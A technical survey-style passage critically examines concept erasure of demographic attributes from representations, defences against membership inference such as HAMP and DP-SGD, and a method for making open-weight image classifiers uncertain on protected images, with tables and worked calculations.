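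The encoder leaked demographic information even from its own training tweets, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Fresh adversaries trained on 90% of those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%. Rare words may explain some of the gap, because the tweets that nearly all of ten fresh adversaries classified the same way contained rarer words, whose vectors were seldom updated in training. But most of the leak was in the LSTM, as Elazar and Goldberg found by combining parts of a leaky encoder and a better-protected one. Adversaries scored 67.8% on the leaky LSTM with the protected word vectors and 59.3% on the protected LSTM with the leaky word vectors.

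Gradient reversal lowers the likelihood of the true attribute and does not maximise entropy, but the result applies to entropy losses too. For an adversary that predicts q(s|z) when the true frequencies are p(s|z), the average loss is

L_adv = H(S | Z) + average of KL(p(s|z) ‖ q(s|z)).

The first term is the real uncertainty about the attribute, and the second is the adversary's error. The encoder can increase the sum by raising either term. When the adversary is at chance, its loss is log 2, but the real uncertainty can be anywhere from zero to log 2. An entropy loss such as MaxEnt-ARL's depends only on q, so it too measures leakage only through the adversary used in training.

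### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, by raising λ from 1 to as much as 5, and by training against several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the fresh adversary's accuracy was with the best setting of each remedy.

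| Training | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mentions) | Age (mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One standard adversary | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Larger adversary | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Heavier weight | 7.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Several adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Even these figures overstate how well the remedies work, because each is the best of several runs scored on the same tweets. The results were also erratic. An adversary with 5,000 units left an age signal of 10.2 points, more than remained without an adversary. Five adversaries worked best for race and gender, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%.

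Another experiment used more realistic data, in which 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group. Without an adversary, the race signal rose to 23.5 points. One standard adversary lowered it to 10.6 and five lowered it to 8.6, but every larger or more heavily weighted adversary did worse than the standard one.

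Later experiments show much the same pattern. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), adversarial training made patients' recorded gender harder to recover from a language model's representations, but a logistic regression probe still did better than chance, even though it was simpler than the two-layer adversary used in training. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a better result for ensembles on chest X-rays. Ensembles lowered the AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing) for predicting demographics from 0.961 to between 0.521 and 0.771, depending on the setting, while the diagnostic score fell by one to three points. Each setting had only one training run.

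### Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, replaced the likelihood term with entropy. Their encoder is BERT, a pretrained language model, and its output e passes through a small two-layer network, the scrubber, to give the representation u. A task classifier c and a training adversary d both read u. The adversary minimises its ordinary cross-entropy, while the encoder, scrubber and task classifier minimise

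L_c(c(u), y) − λ_1 H(d(u)) + λ_2 δ(d(u)).

The middle term is MaxEnt-ARL's entropy loss, up to a constant. The δ term is roughly the probability that the adversary assigns to the true attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found δ unsuitable for attributes with two values, because the scrubber learned to reverse the adversary's predictions. They set λ_2 to zero in eight of their nine experiments, so those eight test the entropy loss directly.

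They also prove that training does not leak the attribute if the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, training converges, and the adversary can predict the attribute from u as well as anyone could. The last condition assumes that the problem Elazar and Goldberg found does not occur. The experiments use a single-layer adversary, whose loss is convex but which can only detect linear patterns, so it meets the first condition but not the last.

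The first step of the proof, that raising the adversary's entropy raises its loss, is also false in general. If the adversary gives the true value a probability of 0.1, changing that probability to 0.5 raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats but lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.69.

Five of the eight datasets are collections of dialogue, and the other three are DIAL, PAN16 and a set of online biographies. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for a probe predicting the attribute.

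| Data and attribute | Random guessing | BERT trained on the task only | Encoder output e | Scrubber output u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender (3 values) | 33.3 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 29.8 |
| Wizard, gender | 50.0 | 67.4 | 63.4 | 54.7 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 50.0 | 72.8 | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| LIGHT, gender | 50.0 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 52.8 |
| OpenSub, gender | 50.0 | 70.2 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Biographies, gender | 50.0 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 57.1 |
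| DIAL, race | 50.0 | 81.7 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
| PAN16, gender | 50.0 | 68.6 | 62.3 | 48.6 |
| PAN16, age | 50.0 | 59.0 | 62.4 | 50.5 |

The scrubber's output reveals much less about authors' demographics than ordinary BERT features do, and the task score fell by at most four points. But race is still clearly recoverable on DIAL, and a leak may not show up in F1. For age, F1 is 50.5 while accuracy is 54.7%.

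The encoder column matters more for distinguishing suppression from erasure. On DIAL and PAN16, the probe still predicted the attribute well above chance from e, the representation just before the scrubber. It predicted age better from e than from BERT trained without an adversary. The entropy loss had much of its effect in the last two layers, so someone with the whole model can recover the attribute from e.

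The Funpedia experiment, the only one to use both adversarial terms, gives some reason to doubt that the entropy term is enough to remove an attribute with three values. The probe's recall was 53.2% with the entropy term alone, 53.9% with the δ term alone and 27.0% with both, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### How many bits the labels take

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured minimum description length, a method that Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced for probes. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t_1 labels, each with K possible values, cost log₂ K bits apiece. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on until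 all the labels have arrived. The total is

L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | their representations),

where p_i is the probe after block i. If a few examples are enough to learn the attribute, the later blocks are cheap and the code is short.

Accuracy measures only the probe's final performance, whereas the code length also reflects how much data the probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov trained one probe to predict parts of speech from word vectors and another to predict tags randomly assigned to words. The random tags gave the higher accuracy, 96.3% against 93.7%, because a large probe can memorise a tag for each word. But transmitting them required a code length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real parts of speech.

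The same difference appears in the scrubber experiments. On OpenSub, training BERT on sentiment without any adversary lowered the gender probe's F1 only from 72.3 to 70.2, but lengthened the code from 192 to 312 kilobits. Gender had become much harder to learn, though someone with enough labelled examples could recover it almost as well as before.

A short code proves that information is present, because the average saving per label can't exceed the mutual information I(S; Z). If the code is long, information may still be present, since a better probe might shorten it. The scrubber's reported code length for gender on PAN16 is 313.9 kilobits for 160,000 labels, or 1.96 bits each, even though a label with two values takes only one bit without a probe. An overconfident probe can cause this, because each confident mistake adds many bits. The reported lengths may still be useful for ranking representations,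 but they don't measure how much information remains.

### Removing differences between group means

Linear concept erasure doesn't use an adversary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when every group has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing each representation with its group's mean can't increase a linear predictor's average loss when the loss is convex. If all the means are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so a constant guess would do at least as well as the original predictor.

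The method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions in which they vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the attribute has two values, this removes one direction. On BERT representations of biographies, logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

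Two groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose that a coordinate h is 0 for every man, +1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet h² identifies everyone's gender. The linear guarantee also applies to average loss rather than accuracy. The rule "woman if h > 0.5" is linear and would be right 75% of the time if half the people are women. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best solution here is a constant.

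*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on image representations from four models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and 0.538–0.554 on new faces. A small neural network reached 0.863–0.903.

They also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, an attacker could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The attack across all patients didn't reveal this leak, because it scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone. Comparing an attack with the task answer, as in the CIFAR results above, can therefore miss a leak. He and colleagues prove that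 when a binary task label and a binary attribute are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal for the task can be linearly safe both overall and within each task class.

### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

*LEACE* conjectures that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear adversary without damaging the representation is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, because the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. With recent methods, the probes that researchers have tried perform close to chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which matches the groups' whole distributions instead of only their means, reports near-random probe accuracy in some settings, achieved mostly by keeping few dimensions.

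Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several erasure methods with a range of nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy any probe reached. On fine-tuned BERT, the best existing method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance on the two DIAL tasks and the biographies. The comparison included Adversarial Scrubber, whose own paper had reported 8.2 points for race on DIAL. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced probe accuracy to roughly chance. It minimises HSIC, a measure of dependence computed directly from the data, instead of training an adversary. With unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

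Erasing demographic information lowers task accuracy. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods on the BERT biographies at a gender accuracy of about 56%, which they describe as approximately chance. Obliviator kept 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Their own method kept about 74% by combining HSIC with a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from the erased one plus the attribute. On representations from a Llama model, they compared methods at a gender accuracy of 63%, and theirs kept 81% accuracy on profession.

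Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence from the attribute would together remove the attribute and nothing else. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is unlikely when the attribute is gender and the information to keep is profession. It also doesn't show that training on a finite sample achieves either condition, so the evidence that a trained eraser works is still that probes failed to recover the attribute.

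## Hiding who was in the training data by lowering confidence

If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person probably has the disease. Membership inference attacks can detect membership because ordinary training pushes predictions toward certainty more on the training examples (members) than on other examples (non-members). *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) measured the difference on Purchase100, a set of shopping records from 100 types of customer. Average prediction entropy was 0.39 nats for members and 0.58 for non-members.

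The simplest attack labels an example a member if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Researchers used to score attacks by overall accuracy. This can be the same for an attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone and one that identifies 5% of members with near-certainty and guesses about the rest, although the second is a much greater threat to those 5%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed measuring the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly labels at most 0.1% of non-members as members. An attack that guesses at random scores 0.1%. All the attack success rates below use this measure unless stated otherwise.

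### HAMP's soft labels and borrowed scores

Chen and Pattabiraman's defence, HAMP, changes both the training and the reported scores. It lowers the true class's probability in each training label from 1 to p and divides the rest equally among the other k − 1 classes. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets p by requiring the label's entropy to be at least γ log k.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and Pattabiraman use γ = 0.95, so the entropy must be 0.95 × log 10 ≈ 2.19 nats. Solving

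−p log p − (1 − p) log((1 − p)/9) = 2.19

gives p ≈ 0.27, which leaves 0.081 for each of the other nine classes. A picture of a dog therefore has a label of 27% dog, 8.1% cat, 8.1% truck and so on. If y′ is this soft label and F(x) the model's prediction for input x, the training loss is

KL(y′ ‖ F(x)) − α H(F(x)).

The second term is the entropy loss used in unlearning, but here it conflicts with classifying the same examples correctly. On Purchase100, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered test accuracy from 81% to 33%.

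After training, HAMP also replaces every score the model reports. It runs the model on random noise and rearranges the resulting scores to match the class ranking in the real prediction. If the real scores for three classes are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the noise gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user sees (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the sizes of the scores no longer depend on the input.

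Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP against nine attacks on five datasets. They assumed the attacker knows how the defence works and already knows half of the members. The table gives the success of the best attack in each case.

| Dataset | Undefended: test accuracy / attack success (%) | HAMP: test accuracy / attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 80.9 / 14.4 | 81.2 / 0.4 |
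| Texas100 (hospital discharges) | 54.8 / 3.9 | 54.4 / 1.2 |
| Location30 (places visited) | 57.4 / 34.7 | 56.3 / 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.6 / 6.2 | 58.9 / 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 / 8.2 | 86.3 / 0.9 |

On average, HAMP reduced attack success from 13.5% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. MemGuard, which only adds noise to the reported scores, left attack success at 6.7%. SELENA, which trains many models on overlapping parts of the data and distils them into one, reduced attack success to 1.1% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

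Label smoothing, which uses the same kind of label but with much lower entropy, left attack success at 5.1% on the three datasets where Chen and Pattabiraman tried it. On Texas100, it raised attack success from 3.9% to 5.6%. A model can overfit to soft labels as it can to hard ones, so softening the labels doesn't guarantee protection.

### Scores and weights

On Purchase100, HAMP's two training changes together lowered attack success from 14.4% to 1.9%. HAMP's third component, replacing the model's scores, lowered attack success only to 8.5% when applied to an undefended model. All three components together lowered it to 0.4%.

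Chen and Pattabiraman also report that HAMP almost eliminated the entropy gap on Purchase100, with 4.485 nats for members and 4.490 for non-members. Both values are surprisingly high, because the soft labels have an entropy of 3.68 nats and minimising the printed loss exactly would give about 3.72. The measurements may therefore include the effect of the score replacement, which makes the two groups look alike regardless of what the weights contain.

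A model's weights depend on an example if training with and without it produces models that behave differently. Replacing the model's output scores can't change this dependence. Soft labels can weaken it, but they still train the model to rank the labelled class first. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled as a truck, a model that never trained on it will probably answer "cat", while a model that memorised it will answer "truck". The answer reveals membership whether the model gives "truck" a probability of 100% or 27%.

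The gap in accuracy between members and non-members is another sign of the dependence. On CIFAR-10, HAMP classified 95.9% of members and 86.3% of non-members correctly. If half the images are members, an attacker who calls every correctly classified image a member would be right 54.8% of the time against HAMP and 56.0% of the time against the undefended model. HAMP therefore barely reduced this attack's accuracy, although the attack is too crude to identify any member with confidence.

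### Label-only and calibrated attacks

*Label-only attacks* use only the predicted class, not the confidence scores. One version shifts or flips an image and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly, which tends to happen more often for members than for non-members. HAMP's training changes reduce this signal. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap between altered members and altered non-members fell from 18.3 to 8.8 points.

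*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) introduced the term "confidence masking" for defences that hide the leak in a model's confidence scores, and noted that by design they can't stop an attack that uses only the predicted labels. Chen and Pattabiraman tested three such attacks. The one that calls every correctly classified example a member has too many false positives to meet the 0.1% limit, and the other two did about as well as guessing. But all three applied the same rule to every example, which works badly because some examples are much harder to classify than others.

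*Calibrated attacks* adjust for how hard each example is to classify. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, trains many reference models, some with the target example and some without it. It converts the probability p that each model gives the labelled class to log(p/(1 − p)), then fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from the rest. The attacker calls the example a member if the target model's score is much more likely under the first distribution. A confidence of 0.99 is weak evidence of membership for an image that every model classifies easily, but 0.60 is strong evidence if models trained without the image give it 0.05.

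Chen and Pattabiraman ran LiRA with 128 reference models trained and modified the same way as the HAMP model, but the attack could use only the scores that HAMP substitutes for the model's own. Testing how much the weights depend on an example requires a calibrated attack that doesn't rely on those scores.

### HAMP on the most exposed examples

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such an attack in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. The attack queries the model on 18 shifted and flipped versions of an image and records which ones the model classifies correctly. A logistic regression, fitted to the reference models' results for the same image, turns these 18 results into a membership score.

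They also argue that averages over a dataset hide the people at greatest risk. Using 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, they measured attack success for each image separately. The success rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image, while the usual calculation over the whole dataset gave about 4%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images, called canaries, as stand-ins for the most exposed examples. They trained 64 models, each on a random half of the canaries. Each model therefore leaves out 250 canaries, which makes 16,000 non-members across all the models, and the 0.1% limit allows 16 of them to be wrongly identified as members.

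For HAMP, the results depended on both the attack and the examples:

| Attack on HAMP | Ordinary images (%) | Mislabelled canaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA on the replaced scores | 2.1 | below 18.5 |
| Label-only attack | nearly 6 | 28.5 |
| LiRA on the original scores | higher than with replaced scores | above 57 |

(The approximate entries follow from the differences that Aerni and colleagues describe.)

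The last row gives the most direct evidence about the weights. When HAMP's training was used without its score replacement, LiRA could identify more than half of the canaries. Even the replaced scores give LiRA some information, because the labelled class receives the largest score when the model ranks it first.

HAMP leaked even though Aerni and colleagues chose its settings, γ = 0.9997 and α = 0.005, to make it as private as possible while keeping 88% accuracy. With that γ, the training label assigns a probability of about 11.2% to the true class and 9.9% to each of the others. The classifier trained on these nearly uniform labels was still accurate, and it memorised many wrong labels.

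RelaxLoss, another defence against overconfidence, reverses the direction of training when the loss falls below a chosen value. Attack success against it was 2.2% on ordinary images and 74.1% on canaries, so HAMP protected the canaries better.

Chen and Pattabiraman had also tried to make examples easier to attack by adding eight wrongly labelled copies of each target to the training data. In that test, HAMP lowered attack success from 52.4% to 0.34%. They report no label-only attack for this test, so much of the drop may come from the score replacement.

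*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented HAMP and the label-only attack, which again succeeded on 28.5% of canaries. The same attack succeeded on only 0.95% of canaries against the paper's own defence, which repeatedly drops the examples with the largest gradients during training. The defence prevents the model from memorising the outliers, so the model also loses whatever it could have learned from them. An attacker who controls the gradients of hundreds of examples could defeat the defence, but that attacker is much stronger than one who only queries the finished model.

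Some later comparisons still rely on confidence scores. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) includes HAMP among its baselines, but all six attacks it lists use the model's confidence in some form, so its results don't show whether HAMP protects against an attacker who ignores confidence.

### How much the attack rates mean in practice

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that researchers have overstated the danger of membership inference. Most tests assume that half of the candidates are members, whereas a real training set is usually a small part of the population. If an attack identifies 28.5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, a candidate it flags is a member 97% of the time when one candidate in ten is a member, and 74% of the time when one in a hundred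 is. On ordinary images, LiRA identified 2.1% of members, which lowers these figures to 70% and 18% at the same false-positive rate.

They also found that ordinary measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images, weaken LiRA considerably while improving the model's accuracy. A developer may therefore get part of HAMP's benefit without using HAMP. But *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that examples far from the centre of their class remain vulnerable even in models that don't overfit. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses earlier work on auditing to reach the same conclusion as Aerni and colleagues, that audits should test the person who is easiest to detect rather than a random one.

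Measurements of vulnerability to membership inference can be biased. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reference models trained on overlapping samples from one fixed dataset vary too little, which makes members look easier to detect than they are. If each model trains on half of the dataset, the variance due to sampling is about half what it should be. The paper also shows that a 0.1% false-positive rate over many examples can hide much higher rates for some of them.

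Aerni and colleagues' models share 49,500 training images, so the first problem could affect their results. They compared this design with one that redraws all the images and found little difference. The gap between 2.1% and 28.5% is also much larger than any effect they measured from the design.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let A be a randomised training algorithm. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

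Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If E is the set of trained models for which an attack answers "member", the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify a member more than 0.27% of the time at ε = 1, or 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the bound is almost 300%, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing at this false-positive rate. Ignoring sampling error, HAMP's 28.5% means that it could not satisfy the definition with any ε below about 5.6.

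The differential privacy bound applies to every record, however unusual, and to every attack, including label-only attacks and attacks that read the weights. HAMP lowers confidence on the training examples but has no such guarantee; its experiments show that particular attacks then fail on average. A certificate that a model is uncertain about chosen images would not be a privacy guarantee either, because it would not compare models trained with and without those images. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee to someone with several records in the dataset, because the stated ε covers only one record.

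The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. Under strong privacy guarantees, the noise greatly reduces accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 60% for private training at ε ≈ 1, compared with more than 99% for ordinary training. Getting above 80% takes an ε of about 8. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests, DP-SGD with ε = 4 had an attack success of only 0.36%, but it lost an average of 24 percentage points of accuracy across three datasets.

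Aerni and colleagues therefore used DP-SGD with much less noise, giving up any meaningful guarantee, and tested it the same way as the other defences.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Attack success on ordinary images (%) | Attack success on exposed examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.5 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP | 88.3 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
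| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.9 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

DP-SGD exposed about a tenth as many canaries as HAMP at the same accuracy, even though its formal ε was above 3,000. Limiting each example's influence on the weights evidently protected the canaries better than lowering the model's confidence in them. HAMP's accuracy was also six points below the undefended model's here, a much larger drop than in Chen and Pattabiraman's tests, because Aerni and colleagues used a stronger HAMP setting and a more accurate undefended model.

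DP-SGD's advantage disappears as accuracy rises. As accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.9%, attack success on exposed examples rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. Aerni and colleagues suggest that a classifier may have to memorise rare training images to recognise similar ones later. If so, the most accurate models can't fully hide that those images were in the training data.

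## Making an open-weight image classifier uncertain about protected images

A prediction can harm someone even when it reveals nothing about the training data. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark on a public health forum, where a compression error badly distorts the image. A health insurer collects photographs from the forum and runs them through a skin-disease classifier that anyone can download. The classifier confidently labels the distorted image as melanoma, and the insurer refuses to cover the person.

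Ashiq and colleagues call protection against this kind of misuse "test-time privacy". The model's provider knows which images to protect, but not who will misuse a prediction or which prediction would cause harm. An insurer might want "melanoma" to justify refusing cover, while a doctor accused of malpractice might want "benign". The provider therefore tries to make the prediction uniform across classes for every protected image while keeping the model accurate on all others.

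Some privacy researchers would object that a working classifier doesn't violate anyone's privacy, and that the leak happened when the photograph became public. Ashiq and colleagues reply that companies train and run models on public data anyway, including corrupted or outdated data.

### Masking, retraining and deliberate errors

A provider that runs the model on its own servers could check each image against a list of protected images and return equal probabilities for all classes when it finds a match. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the network without that check. HAMP's score replacement would also fail, because users could skip that step too.

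Unlearning doesn't make a classifier uncertain about protected images either, because a classifier can make confident predictions about images it never trained on. Ashiq and colleagues retrained a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 without the 100 protected images, and it still gave its top class an average probability of 0.99 on those images. A model trained with differential privacy can also make confident predictions about protected images.

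The provider could instead train the model to give wrong answers on the protected images, but with two classes, an adversary who knows that an image is protected can recover the correct answer by reversing the model's. A confident wrong answer may also be harmful, as it was for the birthmark.

### The objective and its trade-off weight

Let D_f be the protected images, D_r the other training images, and f_w(x) the prediction of a network with weights w. The method minimises

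θ Σ_{x in D_f} KL(f_w(x) ‖ U) + (1 − θ) Σ_{(x,y) in D_r} −log f_w(x)_y.

The first sum is the maximum-entropy loss, and the second is the ordinary classification loss. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy to give up for uniformity.

Training starts from the finished classifier and runs for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Each step takes a batch of 10 protected images and 128 others, computes the gradient of each loss, and updates the whole network using the weighted sum of the gradients. Large networks become confident again on the protected images if training goes on too long, so Ashiq and colleagues save the version with the most uniform predictions on those images among the versions that meet a minimum accuracy (87% on the retained images for CIFAR-10).

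A global minimum of this objective is provably Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights could improve one loss without worsening the other, but training a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach one. On CIFAR-100, a single run with θ = 0.25 gave both lower confidence on the protected images and higher test accuracy (77.5% against 65.5%) than the run with θ = 0.75, the value used in the main experiments. Raising θ to 0.85 lowered test accuracy to 20.6%.

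They also derive how large θ must be to guarantee near-uniform predictions. Setting the last layer's weights to zero makes every prediction uniform, as in the toy model with one hidden coordinate. The first sum is then zero and the second is |D_r| log K. The minimiser must do at least as well overall, so its uniformity loss can't exceed |D_r| log K × (1 − θ)/θ. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on each probability:

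|p_i − 1/K| ≤ √(2 |D_r| log K × (1 − θ)/θ).

For CIFAR-10, with about 42,000 training images and θ = 0.75, the right-hand side of the bound is about 250. The left-hand side can never exceed 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing about uniformity at this θ, and any uniformity observed is an experimental result. Guaranteeing that every probability is within 0.1 of uniform would take a θ above 0.9999999.

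### What the certificate covers

The certified version is meant to let a third party verify that the provider applied the protection. After some ordinary training with the combined loss, it takes one Newton step, which estimates the location of the minimum from the slope and curvature of the loss:

w̃ = w − (H + λI)⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The algorithm then computes an upper limit Δ on the distance between w̃ and the true minimiser, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

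σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 log(1.25/δ)).

The parameters ε and δ have the same form as in differential privacy, but here they limit how well anyone could distinguish the released weights from the minimiser of the combined loss with the same noise added. The guarantee extends to anything an adversary computes from the weights, so a fine-tuning attack would work about equally well on both models. It does not cover how well the attack would work on the minimiser or how uniform the minimiser's predictions are.

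The proof allows non-convex losses, but it assumes that the norm of the weights is at most C, that λ exceeds the largest curvature, and that the gradients and second derivatives of both losses change at limited rates. Ashiq and colleagues treat these rates as settings and suggest using 1 for all of them, so the certificate depends on unmeasured constants.

They tested the certified version using logistic regression (a one-layer classifier) on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits). With their settings of C = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a rate of 1, the formula gives Δ ≈ 2 million. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would then need noise with σ of about 10 million, but they used σ = 0.001. They acknowledge that this makes ε and δ large, but at such values the certificate guarantees practically nothing. At θ = 0.75, the certified step also made the model worse, raising the average top probability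 on protected images from about 0.25 to 0.38 and lowering test accuracy from 88.6% to 87.2%.

Another theorem limits the cost in accuracy. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the loss on the retained images grows by at most a term of order

λC²θ + C²θ².

The limit is zero at θ = 0 and grows with θ. For logistic regression at θ = 1, the limit was 3.37 and the measured increase was 1.68. The proof only holds if λ exceeds the maximum rate of change of the gradients, but the uncertified algorithm uses a λ near zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in the main experiments.

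### Confidence and accuracy after training

Ashiq and colleagues measure uniformity by "confidence distance", which is the probability of the top class minus 1/K, averaged over the protected images, where K is the number of classes. It is zero for a uniform prediction and, with ten classes, 0.9 for a fully certain one. The table gives results for 100 protected images at θ = 0.75. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer kind of image network.

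| Data and network | Confidence distance: original | Retrained | Protected | Test accuracy: original / protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.070 | 98.1 / 99.1 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters), ResNet18 | 0.880 | 0.884 | 0.257 | 92.1 / 94.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet50 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 94.8 / 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.377 | 95.3 / 83.1 |
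| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.270 | 95.2 / 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.902 | 0.765 | 0.298 | 78.3 / 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100, small ViT | 0.942 | 0.883 | 0.036 | 90.1 / 85.1 |
| TinyImageNet, larger ViT | 0.822 | 0.826 | 0.037 | 91.7 / 88.3 |

The paper's main claim is that uncertainty is at least three times stronger than in the original model. This holds in every reported case except CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, where confidence distance fell by a factor of 2.4. The first version of the paper, *Inducing Uncertainty for Test-Time Privacy* (2025), reported an accuracy loss below 0.2%, and the revision calls the loss "marginal". Neither description fits CIFAR-100, where ResNet50 lost almost 13 percentage points. The vision transformers did much better, giving nearly uniform predictions while losing three to five points.

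On SVHN, a simpler method did better than the main one. It gives random labels to slightly altered copies of each protected image and adds them to the data used to retrain the model. This method reduced confidence distance to 0.013 on SVHN, with a test accuracy of 99.4%, but left confidence distance above 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

An adversary can also do better than guessing by taking the model's top class, even when confidence is low, contrary to the paper's claim that the adversary "can only guess". After protection, a two-layer network trained on MNIST had a confidence distance of only 0.037, so its top class had an average probability of about 0.14. That class was still the correct digit for 71% of the protected images, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, the protected ResNet50 was right 48% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

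An adversary can also make the model appear confident again without any training. If one digit has a probability of 0.137 and the other nine share the rest equally, multiplying all the logits by 20 raises the top probability to 0.99. The ranking doesn't change, so the top class is right as often as before. Ashiq and colleagues don't test this.

The insurer's photograph was probably not in the training data, so the method must also work for new images. Ashiq and colleagues protect such images by first fine-tuning the model on them and then applying the same algorithm. Confidence distance on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50 was 0.390 when half of the protected images were new and 0.270 when all of them came from the training data.

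### Attacks that alter the image

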